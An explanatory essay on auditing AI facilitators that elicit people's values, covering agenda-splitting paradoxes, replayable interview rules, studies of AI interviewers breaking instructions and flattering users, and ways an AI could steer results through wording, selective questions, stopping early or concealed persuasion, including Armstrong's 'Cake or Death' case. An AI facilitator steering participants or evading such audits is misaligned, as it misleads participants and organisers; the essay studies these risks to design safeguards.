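|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board accepts both new statements, which together imply that prices will rise. Nobody has changed their mind, and the order of the two votes makes no difference. Members 2 and 3 agree that prices won't rise, but member 2 expects no growth while member 3 expects growth without inflation, so each loses one of the two votes.

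Splitting a question into more parts can make this worse. Suppose an AI may read its users' messages only if five conditions all hold, and 100 people vote on each condition. For each one, a different 20 people think it fails. Every condition passes with 80 votes, so the combined result is that the AI may read the messages, even though all 100 people think it may not. A facilitator that wants a proposal to pass could therefore split the case for it into many necessary conditions and ask about each one separately.

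### When two agendas pose the same problem

The chair might reply that the new questions cover the same subject as the old one. Dietrich tests this by comparing the agendas' scopes. An agenda's scope consists of every statement that any complete and consistent set of answers would settle. For example, if the board votes on one statement about growth and another about prices, its answers also settle whether both are true. Two agendas with the same scope are equivalent, meaning that they pose essentially the same problem in different words.

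The chair's agenda fails this test. If the board rejected growth, the two new votes would leave the question of prices open, because prices can rise without growth.

But even equivalent agendas can lead to opposite results. Suppose one agenda asks whether GDP will grow and whether prices will rise. The other also asks whether GDP will grow, but its second question is whether either both will happen or neither will. Anyone who knows a member's answers to one pair of questions can work out their answers to the other. The three members hold the same views as before.

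| | GDP will grow | Prices will rise | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the first agenda, the board predicts growth without rising prices. Under the second, it predicts growth and concludes that prices will rise too.

### Why a better voting rule does not solve this

Dietrich proves that changing the voting rule rarely helps. The theorem covers groups of three or more whose members may hold any complete and consistent views, and which must reach complete and consistent verdicts themselves. It combines two conditions:

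- Independence: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement.
- Implicit consensus preservation: if every member's views imply something, the group's verdicts must imply it too, even if it was never on the agenda.

For almost every agenda, the only rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one particular member's views. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues (a statement and its negation count as one issue) and nested agendas, in which each statement implies the next, such as "prices will grow by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and so on.

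Each of the two conditions blocks a kind of manipulation. Without independence, an agenda-setter can sometimes reverse the verdict on one question by adding or removing others. Without implicit consensus preservation, an agenda-setter may be able to reverse a conclusion that every member supports, as in the example of the five conditions. Dietrich also considers a stricter demand, that no verdict, stated or implied, should ever depend on the agenda. With two or more issues, only dictatorships and rules that ignore the members' views can meet it.

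The consensus condition is arguably too strong. It in effect requires the group's complete set of answers to always match some member's, though not always the same member's, and a reasonable compromise might match nobody's. A weaker requirement is that the group adopt any complete set of views that all its members share, but this doesn't help with every task. When a group ranks three or more options, only dictatorships satisfy both independence and the weaker requirement.

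The exception for nested agendas is useful in practice. Organisers could ask whether an AI should be free to spend $10 without permission, then $100, then $1,000. Each person has a limit on this scale, so people can always be ordered by their limits, as in List's favourable case, and the majority's verdicts stay consistent. Adding a question about $500 would not change the other verdicts. However, few questions about values fit on a single scale.

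### Three ways to combine the answers

If the organisers can't make the split irrelevant, they can at least state in advance which answers will decide the result. A conclusion-based procedure asks only the final question, while a premise-based one asks only for the reasons and derives the conclusion from them.

*Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich, 2015) generalises the premise-based procedure. Someone first declares which statements are relevant to which others. The group votes on the most basic statements, then moves on to those that depend on them. As in List's step-by-step model, the group adopts whatever its earlier verdicts imply and votes on the rest. Unlike List's model, which takes the statements one at a time, this procedure allows several to have equal priority.

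| Rule for the central bank | Will prices rise? | What it protects | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about prices | No | The majority's answer to the question itself | People who agree on the answer for different reasons |
| Ask only about growth and its implication | Yes | The majority's view of each reason | Whoever selects the reasons |
| Treat growth and its implication as basic, and prices as dependent | Yes | The declared reasons, with a direct vote if they settle nothing | Whoever declares the priorities |
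| Treat growth and prices as basic, and the implication as dependent | No | The two forecasts, at the expense of the theory that links them | Whoever declares the priorities |

The second and third rules differ if the premises leave the conclusion open. If member 3 also expected no growth, the board would reject the growth premise, and the premise-based procedure would give no verdict on prices. Under the priority rule, the board would then vote directly on prices and decide that they won't rise.

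Priority rules can also produce contradictions, but Dietrich proves that they don't if two conditions hold. First, if A is relevant to B, and B to C, then A must count as relevant to C. Second, statements on separate branches must not be logically connected. If each comparison between two options in Kim, Lee and Sam's majority cycle has its own branch, the second condition fails and the group accepts the whole cycle.

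Some philosophers think that an agreement carries little weight if people reach it for incompatible reasons, as members 2 and 3 do. This seems right when an AI will apply the findings to cases nobody asked about, because it needs to know the reasons, but wrong when the participants have to live with one particular decision. In the example of the five conditions, telling 100 opponents that they had approved the proposal would be hard to justify, however carefully they had voted on the parts.

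### What makes a rule auditable

Publishing the rule does little good unless outsiders can tell whether the facilitator followed it. The organisers should publish the rule and the exact wording of the questions before the first interview. Like a branching plan, the rule should determine each question from the record so far alone. The facilitator should log every departure from the rule and the reason for it. Outsiders can then check the interview by applying the rule to the record step by step.

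Here is a short rule for the question about cheating. It uses four statements:

- Harm: "Cheating seriously harms other pupils."
- Duty: "If cheating seriously harms other pupils, an AI tutor should report it."
- Report: "An AI tutor should report cheating."
- Warning: "The tutor should warn the pupil before reporting."

The facilitator must follow these steps:

1. Ask about harm and duty, starting with harm if the participant's randomly assigned number is odd and with duty if it is even.
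2. If the participant accepts both, record "report" as accepted. Otherwise, ask about it directly.
3. If the record shows "report" as accepted, ask about the warning. Otherwise, stop.
4. Treat "unsure" as an answer, and never repeat a question.
5. Log any departure from these steps and give a reason.

Suppose an auditor replays the interview with participant 7.

| Turn | Question asked | Answer | Question the rule required | Departure logged |
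|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm | Yes | Harm | None needed |
| 2 | Duty | Unsure | Duty | None needed |
| 3 | Duty, reworded | Yes | Report | No |
| 4 | Warning | Yes | Depends on the missing answer about reporting | No |

The facilitator recorded that participant 7 wants the tutor to report cheating, because the participant eventually accepted both premises. Someone who saw only the final answers would notice nothing wrong, but the replay shows that the facilitator pressed an undecided person and skipped the direct question. The auditor can't work out the missing answer, so the organisers must either ask the participant the direct question or leave the interview out.

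This replay needs only the record and a short computer program, whereas repeating the interview would require the original AI, which may no longer be available. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to interview its first group of participants. The model's developer then withdrew it from the service the study was using, so a later model interviewed the second group.

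An auditor can also split the question in a different but equivalent way. If the central bank's members have voted on growth and prices, the auditor can derive each member's answer to "both or neither" and count the votes again. If the conclusion flips, as it does here, the organisers should report that it depends on how the question was split. The recount assumes that people would have answered the unasked question consistently with their other answers, and they may not.

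The sample rule never puts the direct question to participants who accept both premises, so nobody learns whether they would have rejected the conclusion. The organisers could fix this with little extra effort by also asking a random tenth of these participants the direct question.

### Whether AI facilitators follow their instructions

AI interviewers seem to do well with rigid questionnaires. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews three studies of AI voice interviewers, one of which used a 123-question survey with branches. None of the studies reported that the AI had invented a question or asked one out of order, though they may not all have checked every interview.

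More open interviews give worse results. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice model interview 15 students about their use of AI. They told it to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question had more than one. Students often answered only the first, so combining questions in effect changed which ones they answered.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI job interviewer with simulated candidates designed to put pressure on the interviewer's rules. One model, Qwen3-32B, clearly broke its rule on structured assessment in 81.1% of conversations, mostly when the candidate redirected the discussion. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary interviews, where candidates aren't designed to test the rules.

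The most detailed evidence comes from *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027; released in September 2026 ahead of the conference), which audits the transcripts of a randomised trial. In the trial, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked with an agent based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions on a written form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

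Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 turns from both studies and compared the agent's behaviour with its instructions, which the trial's designers had rewritten after the first study.

| Instruction | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| End with the scripted closing | Second | Complied in 98% of sessions |
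| Ask only one question at a time | First | Demanded two or more answers in 39% of turns |
| Collect at least 15 responses | First | Complied in 7% of sessions |
| Do not automatically validate what the user says | Second | Praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged the user in 1.2% of turns |

The agent also challenged people in about 1% of turns in the first study, where nobody had asked it to. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only instructions that someone could check from the transcript, and they recommend writing rules that way. For example, "do not be overly agreeable" could become "use at most one affirming clause per turn". However, the agent also broke two rules that anyone could check by counting, so making a rule checkable helps auditors catch a breach but doesn't prevent it.

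In a safer design, an ordinary program would choose each question by applying the published rule, and the AI would only read the question out and record the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which the system checks each question against the protocol before the AI speaks. The check takes time, and long pauses had already left some students in their study unsure whether the AI was still listening.

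The trial also shows that following a rule can cause problems. The designers told the agent to get a decision at each stage, such as one career goal or one obstacle. In the second study, 15.3% of the replies to these requests were not decisions, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded those commitments less firmly than any others. People who used the written form got each request only once, and any answer was accepted.

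Among 107 people, those who were asked more often for a decision reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers controlled for their doubt at the start. Of 32 such associations, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It is unclear whether the requests caused the doubt, since indecisive people would both be asked more often and feel more doubt. Still, the finding is a good reason to treat "unsure" as an answer, as the sample rule does.

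### A system that rewrites its own questions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a user's wishes into a tree of decisions. The user makes a short request, such as asking for a Spanish-language news website. A model divides the request into five broad areas, divides those further, and works through the branches one at a time. Most questions ask the user to choose or rank options, but "don't know" and "don't care" can also be given as answers. After each branch, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree.

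Zhou and colleagues tested the approach by comparing the resulting plans with detailed target plans that the simulated users had in mind. With GPT-5, the plans met 67.0% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. The main test covered 37 websites, and one real person tried the system on ten cases.

A facilitator that worked like this could steer people's values in several ways. In the news example, the user ranked professionals as the most important readers and chose data journalism as the site's main strength. The model then deleted the branch on market analysis, including its questions about competitors and readers' habits. It also labelled some options "recommended", and in one exchange the real user answered two of three questions with just that word. Its instructions allowed it to skip a question if it knew the best answer. Skipping questions for that reason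 would defeat the purpose of asking people what they value, though it may be sensible for web design.

The full instructions are public, but that doesn't make the system auditable. The model judges after each branch whether the remaining plan still fits the user's needs, so an outsider can't work out from the answers which branches it should have kept. The paper warns that accumulated preferences may amplify early misunderstandings. For value elicitation, the organisers could save every version of the tree, state exactly when the model may delete a branch, and let participants reopen deleted ones.

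### What a published rule costs

Like a fixed order, a published rule is rigid. A participant might answer "unsure" because cheating in a practice exercise seems different from cheating in an exam, and the sample rule gives the facilitator no way to explore that difference. The protocols in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) set out a sequence of core questions but let the AI add short follow-ups. An elicitation could do the same and count only the answers to the core questions. The follow-ups could still influence later core answers, so the facilitator should log them, and the organisers should omit them for a random group of participants to measure their effect.

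Publishing the rule also helps participants who want to game it. In the central bank example, member 3 expects growth but doesn't want the board to conclude that prices will rise. Under the priority rule that treats growth as basic, member 3 can falsely vote against growth. This forces a direct vote on prices, which member 3's side wins. The organisers could limit this by publishing only a hash of the rule beforehand and revealing the text after the interviews, but then critics couldn't object to the rule until the interviews were over.

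Audits also create a privacy problem, because a transcript about someone's values can reveal a lot about them. Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in their transcripts, but people had named schools, employers and relatives, so the team kept the full transcripts private and published only paraphrases. Replaying the sample rule requires only the participant's number, the questions and the answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". Even those could identify someone in a longer interview, since 20 yes-or-no questions have over a million possible combinations of answers. Auditors would also need the full transcript or recording to check that the facilitator had not changed the wording. The organisers could give a few auditors confidential access to this material and publish only totals.

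A program can replay thousands of interviews in seconds, but checking them for slanted wording takes much longer. Reading 5,000 transcripts at half an hour each would take one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Nepal and colleagues had two people classify a sample of 200 turns, then tested language models against those classifications before using them on the rest. The model that handled most categories did badly at recognising when the agent had challenged someone, so they used a different one for that. Auditors who rely on AI would need to run similar tests for each kind of slant they want to detect.

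The hardest drawback to reduce is the discretion the rule gives its author. The sample rule makes harm to other pupils the basic issue. Another author might have started with whether pupils should be able to trust their tutor, and might have reached the opposite conclusion with the same participants. Even an independent author has to make this choice. A replay can't reveal a slanted choice, because a facilitator could follow the sample rule perfectly and never ask anyone about trust. Publishing the rule before the interviews at least gives critics time to point out the omission and propose a different split, which the organisers can then try on a random half of the participants.

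## Steering that remains when order no longer matters

An elicitation can still be steered even if it gives the same result under every order of its questions. The AI may control the wording, the facts and arguments participants hear, when the questions stop, and the model that stands in for a participant. If it uses any of these to push every run in the same direction, a convergence check won't detect this, because it only compares the runs with each other.

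Slanted wording can even help an elicitation pass a check for order effects. Suppose that, with neutral wording, 53% of participants support a proposal under one order and 43% under another. The elicitation fails a check that requires the same side to win under both orders. If slanted wording adds 12 points under each order, support becomes 65% and 55%, and the elicitation passes. A stricter check that compared the percentages would still detect the 10-point order effect, but not the slant, because the slant raises both figures equally. As in Google DeepMind's experiment with moral dilemmas, more agreement does not imply a better answer.

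### Wording

Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem with a case called "Cake or Death". An AI is unsure whether people value cake or death. If it asks them a dull question, they answer "cake", but if it asks a seductively worded one, they answer "death". If the AI assumes that people are rational, it can explain both answers by concluding that they value cake in worlds where it asks the dull question and death in worlds where it asks the seductive one. No answer contradicts this theory. The AI can then ask whichever question gives it the easier goal, so it can ask the seductive question and start killing people if that is easier than baking cakes.

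Telling the AI to treat its question as a special kind of action does not solve this. Once asked, the question is just a vibration in the air, and the AI can attribute preferences about vibrations to people too. Armstrong concludes that the AI must know that people are irrational, recognise this case as an example, and have sound principles for deciding how to ask. A rule about order provides none of these. If the seductive question works equally well whether it comes first or last, the AI can follow a randomly drawn order and still get the answer "death".

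Real wording effects are less dramatic, but they can be just as hard to see in the answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so each person's answers looked sensible.

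In another of their experiments, 132 people heard an unpleasant sound. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and the others said whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times each. Each person always got the durations in the same order, either shortest to longest or longest to shortest. People who started with the 50-cent question asked for 59.6 cents on average, and those who started with the 10-cent question asked for 39.8. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds. The gap between the groups appeared under both orders and did not shrink over the nine rounds.

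In a third experiment, a convergence check would catch one effect and miss another. People asked for $5.56 to hear a 300-second sound if a shorter one came first, but $3.65 if a longer one did, and comparing the two orders reveals this effect. But people with high social security numbers also asked for more on average ($5.76) than people with low ones ($3.55), and that gap remains after averaging over both orders.

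Agreement between participants is no better a test. When Ariely and colleagues had small groups bid against each other for payments to hear the sound, the bids within each group moved closer together. But groups that had started with a price of $1 did not converge with those that started with 10 cents. People who deliberate together after the same slanted introduction could likewise reach a consensus that reflects that slant.

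Later studies have had mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that another team's reported failure to replicate the result was consistent with it. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to produce a price for a bottle of wine. Those with high rolls then wanted €6.07 for the bottle and those with low rolls €5.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

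Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed 19 studies that paid people according to their answers. The starting number had no effect where it was plainly random, but a sizeable effect where people could take it as information. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger review of 2,601 results, likewise found a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none for random numbers. The weaker effect of random numbers is little reassurance about an AI facilitator, because a participant who hears "Would you let an AI spend $500 without asking you?" will probably assume that someone had a reason for choosing $500.

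Rankings may be harder to steer than amounts. The social security numbers changed the price people put on the sound, but not how annoying they found it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. With only 90 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

### Where order ends and wording begins

Some effects of wording may really be effects of order. In the earlier example of a disease threatening 600 people, Gold and List suggest that people consider different principles first depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. If so, the organisers could turn both principles into questions. Half the participants would first say whether it is worth risking that nobody is saved, and the other half whether it is acceptable to condemn some people to certain death. If the two halves then chose different programmes, a convergence check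 would reveal the conflict between principles that gave the wording its effect.

But the "path" in Gold and List's model can reflect how prominent each consideration is in someone's mind, rather than a sequence in time. A facilitator that talks about "saving" people in every question might keep that thought prominent throughout, so that every order of questions favours the certain programme.

Gold and List extend their account to the kind of answer people are asked to give. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, each worth $1.40 on average. One gave an 80% chance of winning $2 and the other a 20% chance of winning $9, with a small loss otherwise. People tended to prefer playing the first but to set a higher selling price for the second. When the researchers repeated the study in a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the other one.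 Gold and List suggest that people think first about the chance of winning when they choose, and first about the prize when they set a price. A facilitator that asked only for prices could therefore find that people value the riskier gamble more, whatever the order of its questions.

Order safeguards can detect a framing effect if the consideration that causes it has its own question and the organisers move that question. They miss it if the cause is something every version shares, such as the wording or an introduction. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the cause did move. People heard three different sounds, each with a suggested price, and the prices either rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or fell from 90 to 50 to 10. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three prices, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 asked for 45.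 Comparing the two orders reveals this effect, which would have gone undetected if everyone had started at 90 cents.

Even this boundary depends on unsettled psychology. Kahneman and Tversky explained the disease results differently, arguing that the wording makes outcomes look like gains or losses, and that people avoid risks when they see gains but take them when they see losses. If that is the whole explanation, changing the order of the two principles might reveal nothing. Gold and List say that more research is needed on when a change of presentation changes the path.

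### Facts and arguments

A facilitator can also ask neutral questions but slant what people hear between them. A one-sided briefing given to every participant can push them all the same way, whatever order the questions come in. The most direct measurements of such steering come from studies of shopping, where researchers know which product they told the AI to promote.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The assistant was instructed to favour one of them without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other product. Of the participants, 39% did not notice the steering. It also worked on those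 who did, though less strongly.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used newer models and had 2,012 people choose a real reward, an e-book they would receive after the study. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The last column of the table shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

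| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

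The two chatbots without labels or concealment allow a rough comparison between the effects of order and argument. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first raised that by about 7 points, and arguing for them added another 34. Randomising the list would have removed only the smaller effect.

Labels helped people identify the promoted books but gave them little protection, as the 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices was not statistically significant. Without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot argued openly, and only 14.6% when it concealed its intent. Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive, so auditors who force a facilitator to be subtle may reduce its influence even if they never catch it steering.

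Asking participants afterwards whether they stand by the result may not help much either. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in exchange for their book. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about 5 points. The experiment shows that people can stand by a choice that an AI steered them towards. But some of these people may have become interested in the book, and choosing an e-book matters much less than choosing a moral principle, so the experiment does not show how far an AI could move people's values.

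A facilitator can also slant the facts without being told to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, so the typical effect is probably much smaller. Still, a facilitator that summarises each side's arguments before every question could repeat the same slant whatever order the questions come in.

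### The moment at which questions stop

Choosing when to stop can undo the protection of a random order. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to five of ten questions about whether to trust an AI with some task, and "no" to the other five, whatever the order. Asking all ten always gives a tie. But a facilitator free to stop early can stop with "yes" ahead in five out of six random orders. It could stop with "no" ahead equally often for the same person.

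With n answers on each side, the share of orders in which a chosen side leads at some point is:

n / (n + 1)

For 40 questions, n is 20 and the share is 20/21, or about 95.2%. So a rule that accepts only conclusions supported by at least 95% of orders could accept this one, although the person's answers are evenly balanced.

A facilitator can also stop before it reaches the considerations on one side. In Gold and List's model, a person may decide as soon as they reach the main question, without having considered everything relevant. In the disease example, the facilitator might first get someone to accept these three statements:

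- The first programme certainly saves some people.
- The second might save nobody.
- That risk is not worth taking.

The person chooses the first programme after hearing the three statements in any of the six possible orders. Three matching statements about deaths lead to the second programme in all six orders. Either interview would pass a convergence check if the facilitator asked for a decision after the third statement.

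Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, measured something similar with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed preferences and honestly answered one question. A separate model, which did not know who the sponsor was, then recommended a product. In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort says "comfort", but so does one who cares most about the third feature and least about battery life. Both get the comfortable pair, which is wrong for the second shopper.

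Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to leave out the rival's main strength. Each conversation had only one question, so order could not explain the difference. An AI judge checked 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer.

Li then tested a stopping rule. The assistant had to ask a neutral question before recommending anything if the answer was compatible with preferences that would make the recommendation a poor one. The rule triggered this question in 60% of the one-sided cases and removed almost all the harm, but asking the neutral question at the start worked just as well. The experiment used invented preferences and explicit instructions to mislead. When the instructions only mentioned that the platform would benefit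 from one product, the recommendations did not change.

### The model that stands in for a participant

If an AI simulates participants instead of interviewing them, every run can contain the same errors. Suppose 55 of 100 people put privacy before convenience, and a model predicts 79 of the 100 answers correctly, roughly the accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported for survey answers. If all 21 errors turn supporters of privacy into supporters of convenience, the simulation finds 34 for privacy and 66 for convenience. If the model instead gets 12 supporters of privacy and 9 supporters of convenience wrong, privacy still wins by 52 to 48. The two models are equally accurate, and if each stores one answer per person, the order of questions doesn't change either result, but a facilitator that can choose between the models can still choose the winner.

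Evidence from shopping suggests such errors could be substantial. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a benchmark of 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which language models given only a prompt poorly predicted what shoppers did next. It also cites an experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages strongly and predictably shifted AI agents' choices. An AI that learned what sways a simulated participant could therefore steer the simulation even if the same tactic would fail on the real person.

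A simulation can also follow its instructions without answering as a real person would. In a small test, Li invented a shopper's preferences, gave them to a language model, and asked it to answer as that shopper. All 24 answers matched the preferences, but with no real shopper for comparison, the test could not show whether one would have answered the same way.

For ordinary elicitation, the organisers can interview a random sample of the people the AI simulated and check whether its errors favour one side. They cannot do this for extrapolation, because the real participants have not yet done the reflection the model is supposed to predict.
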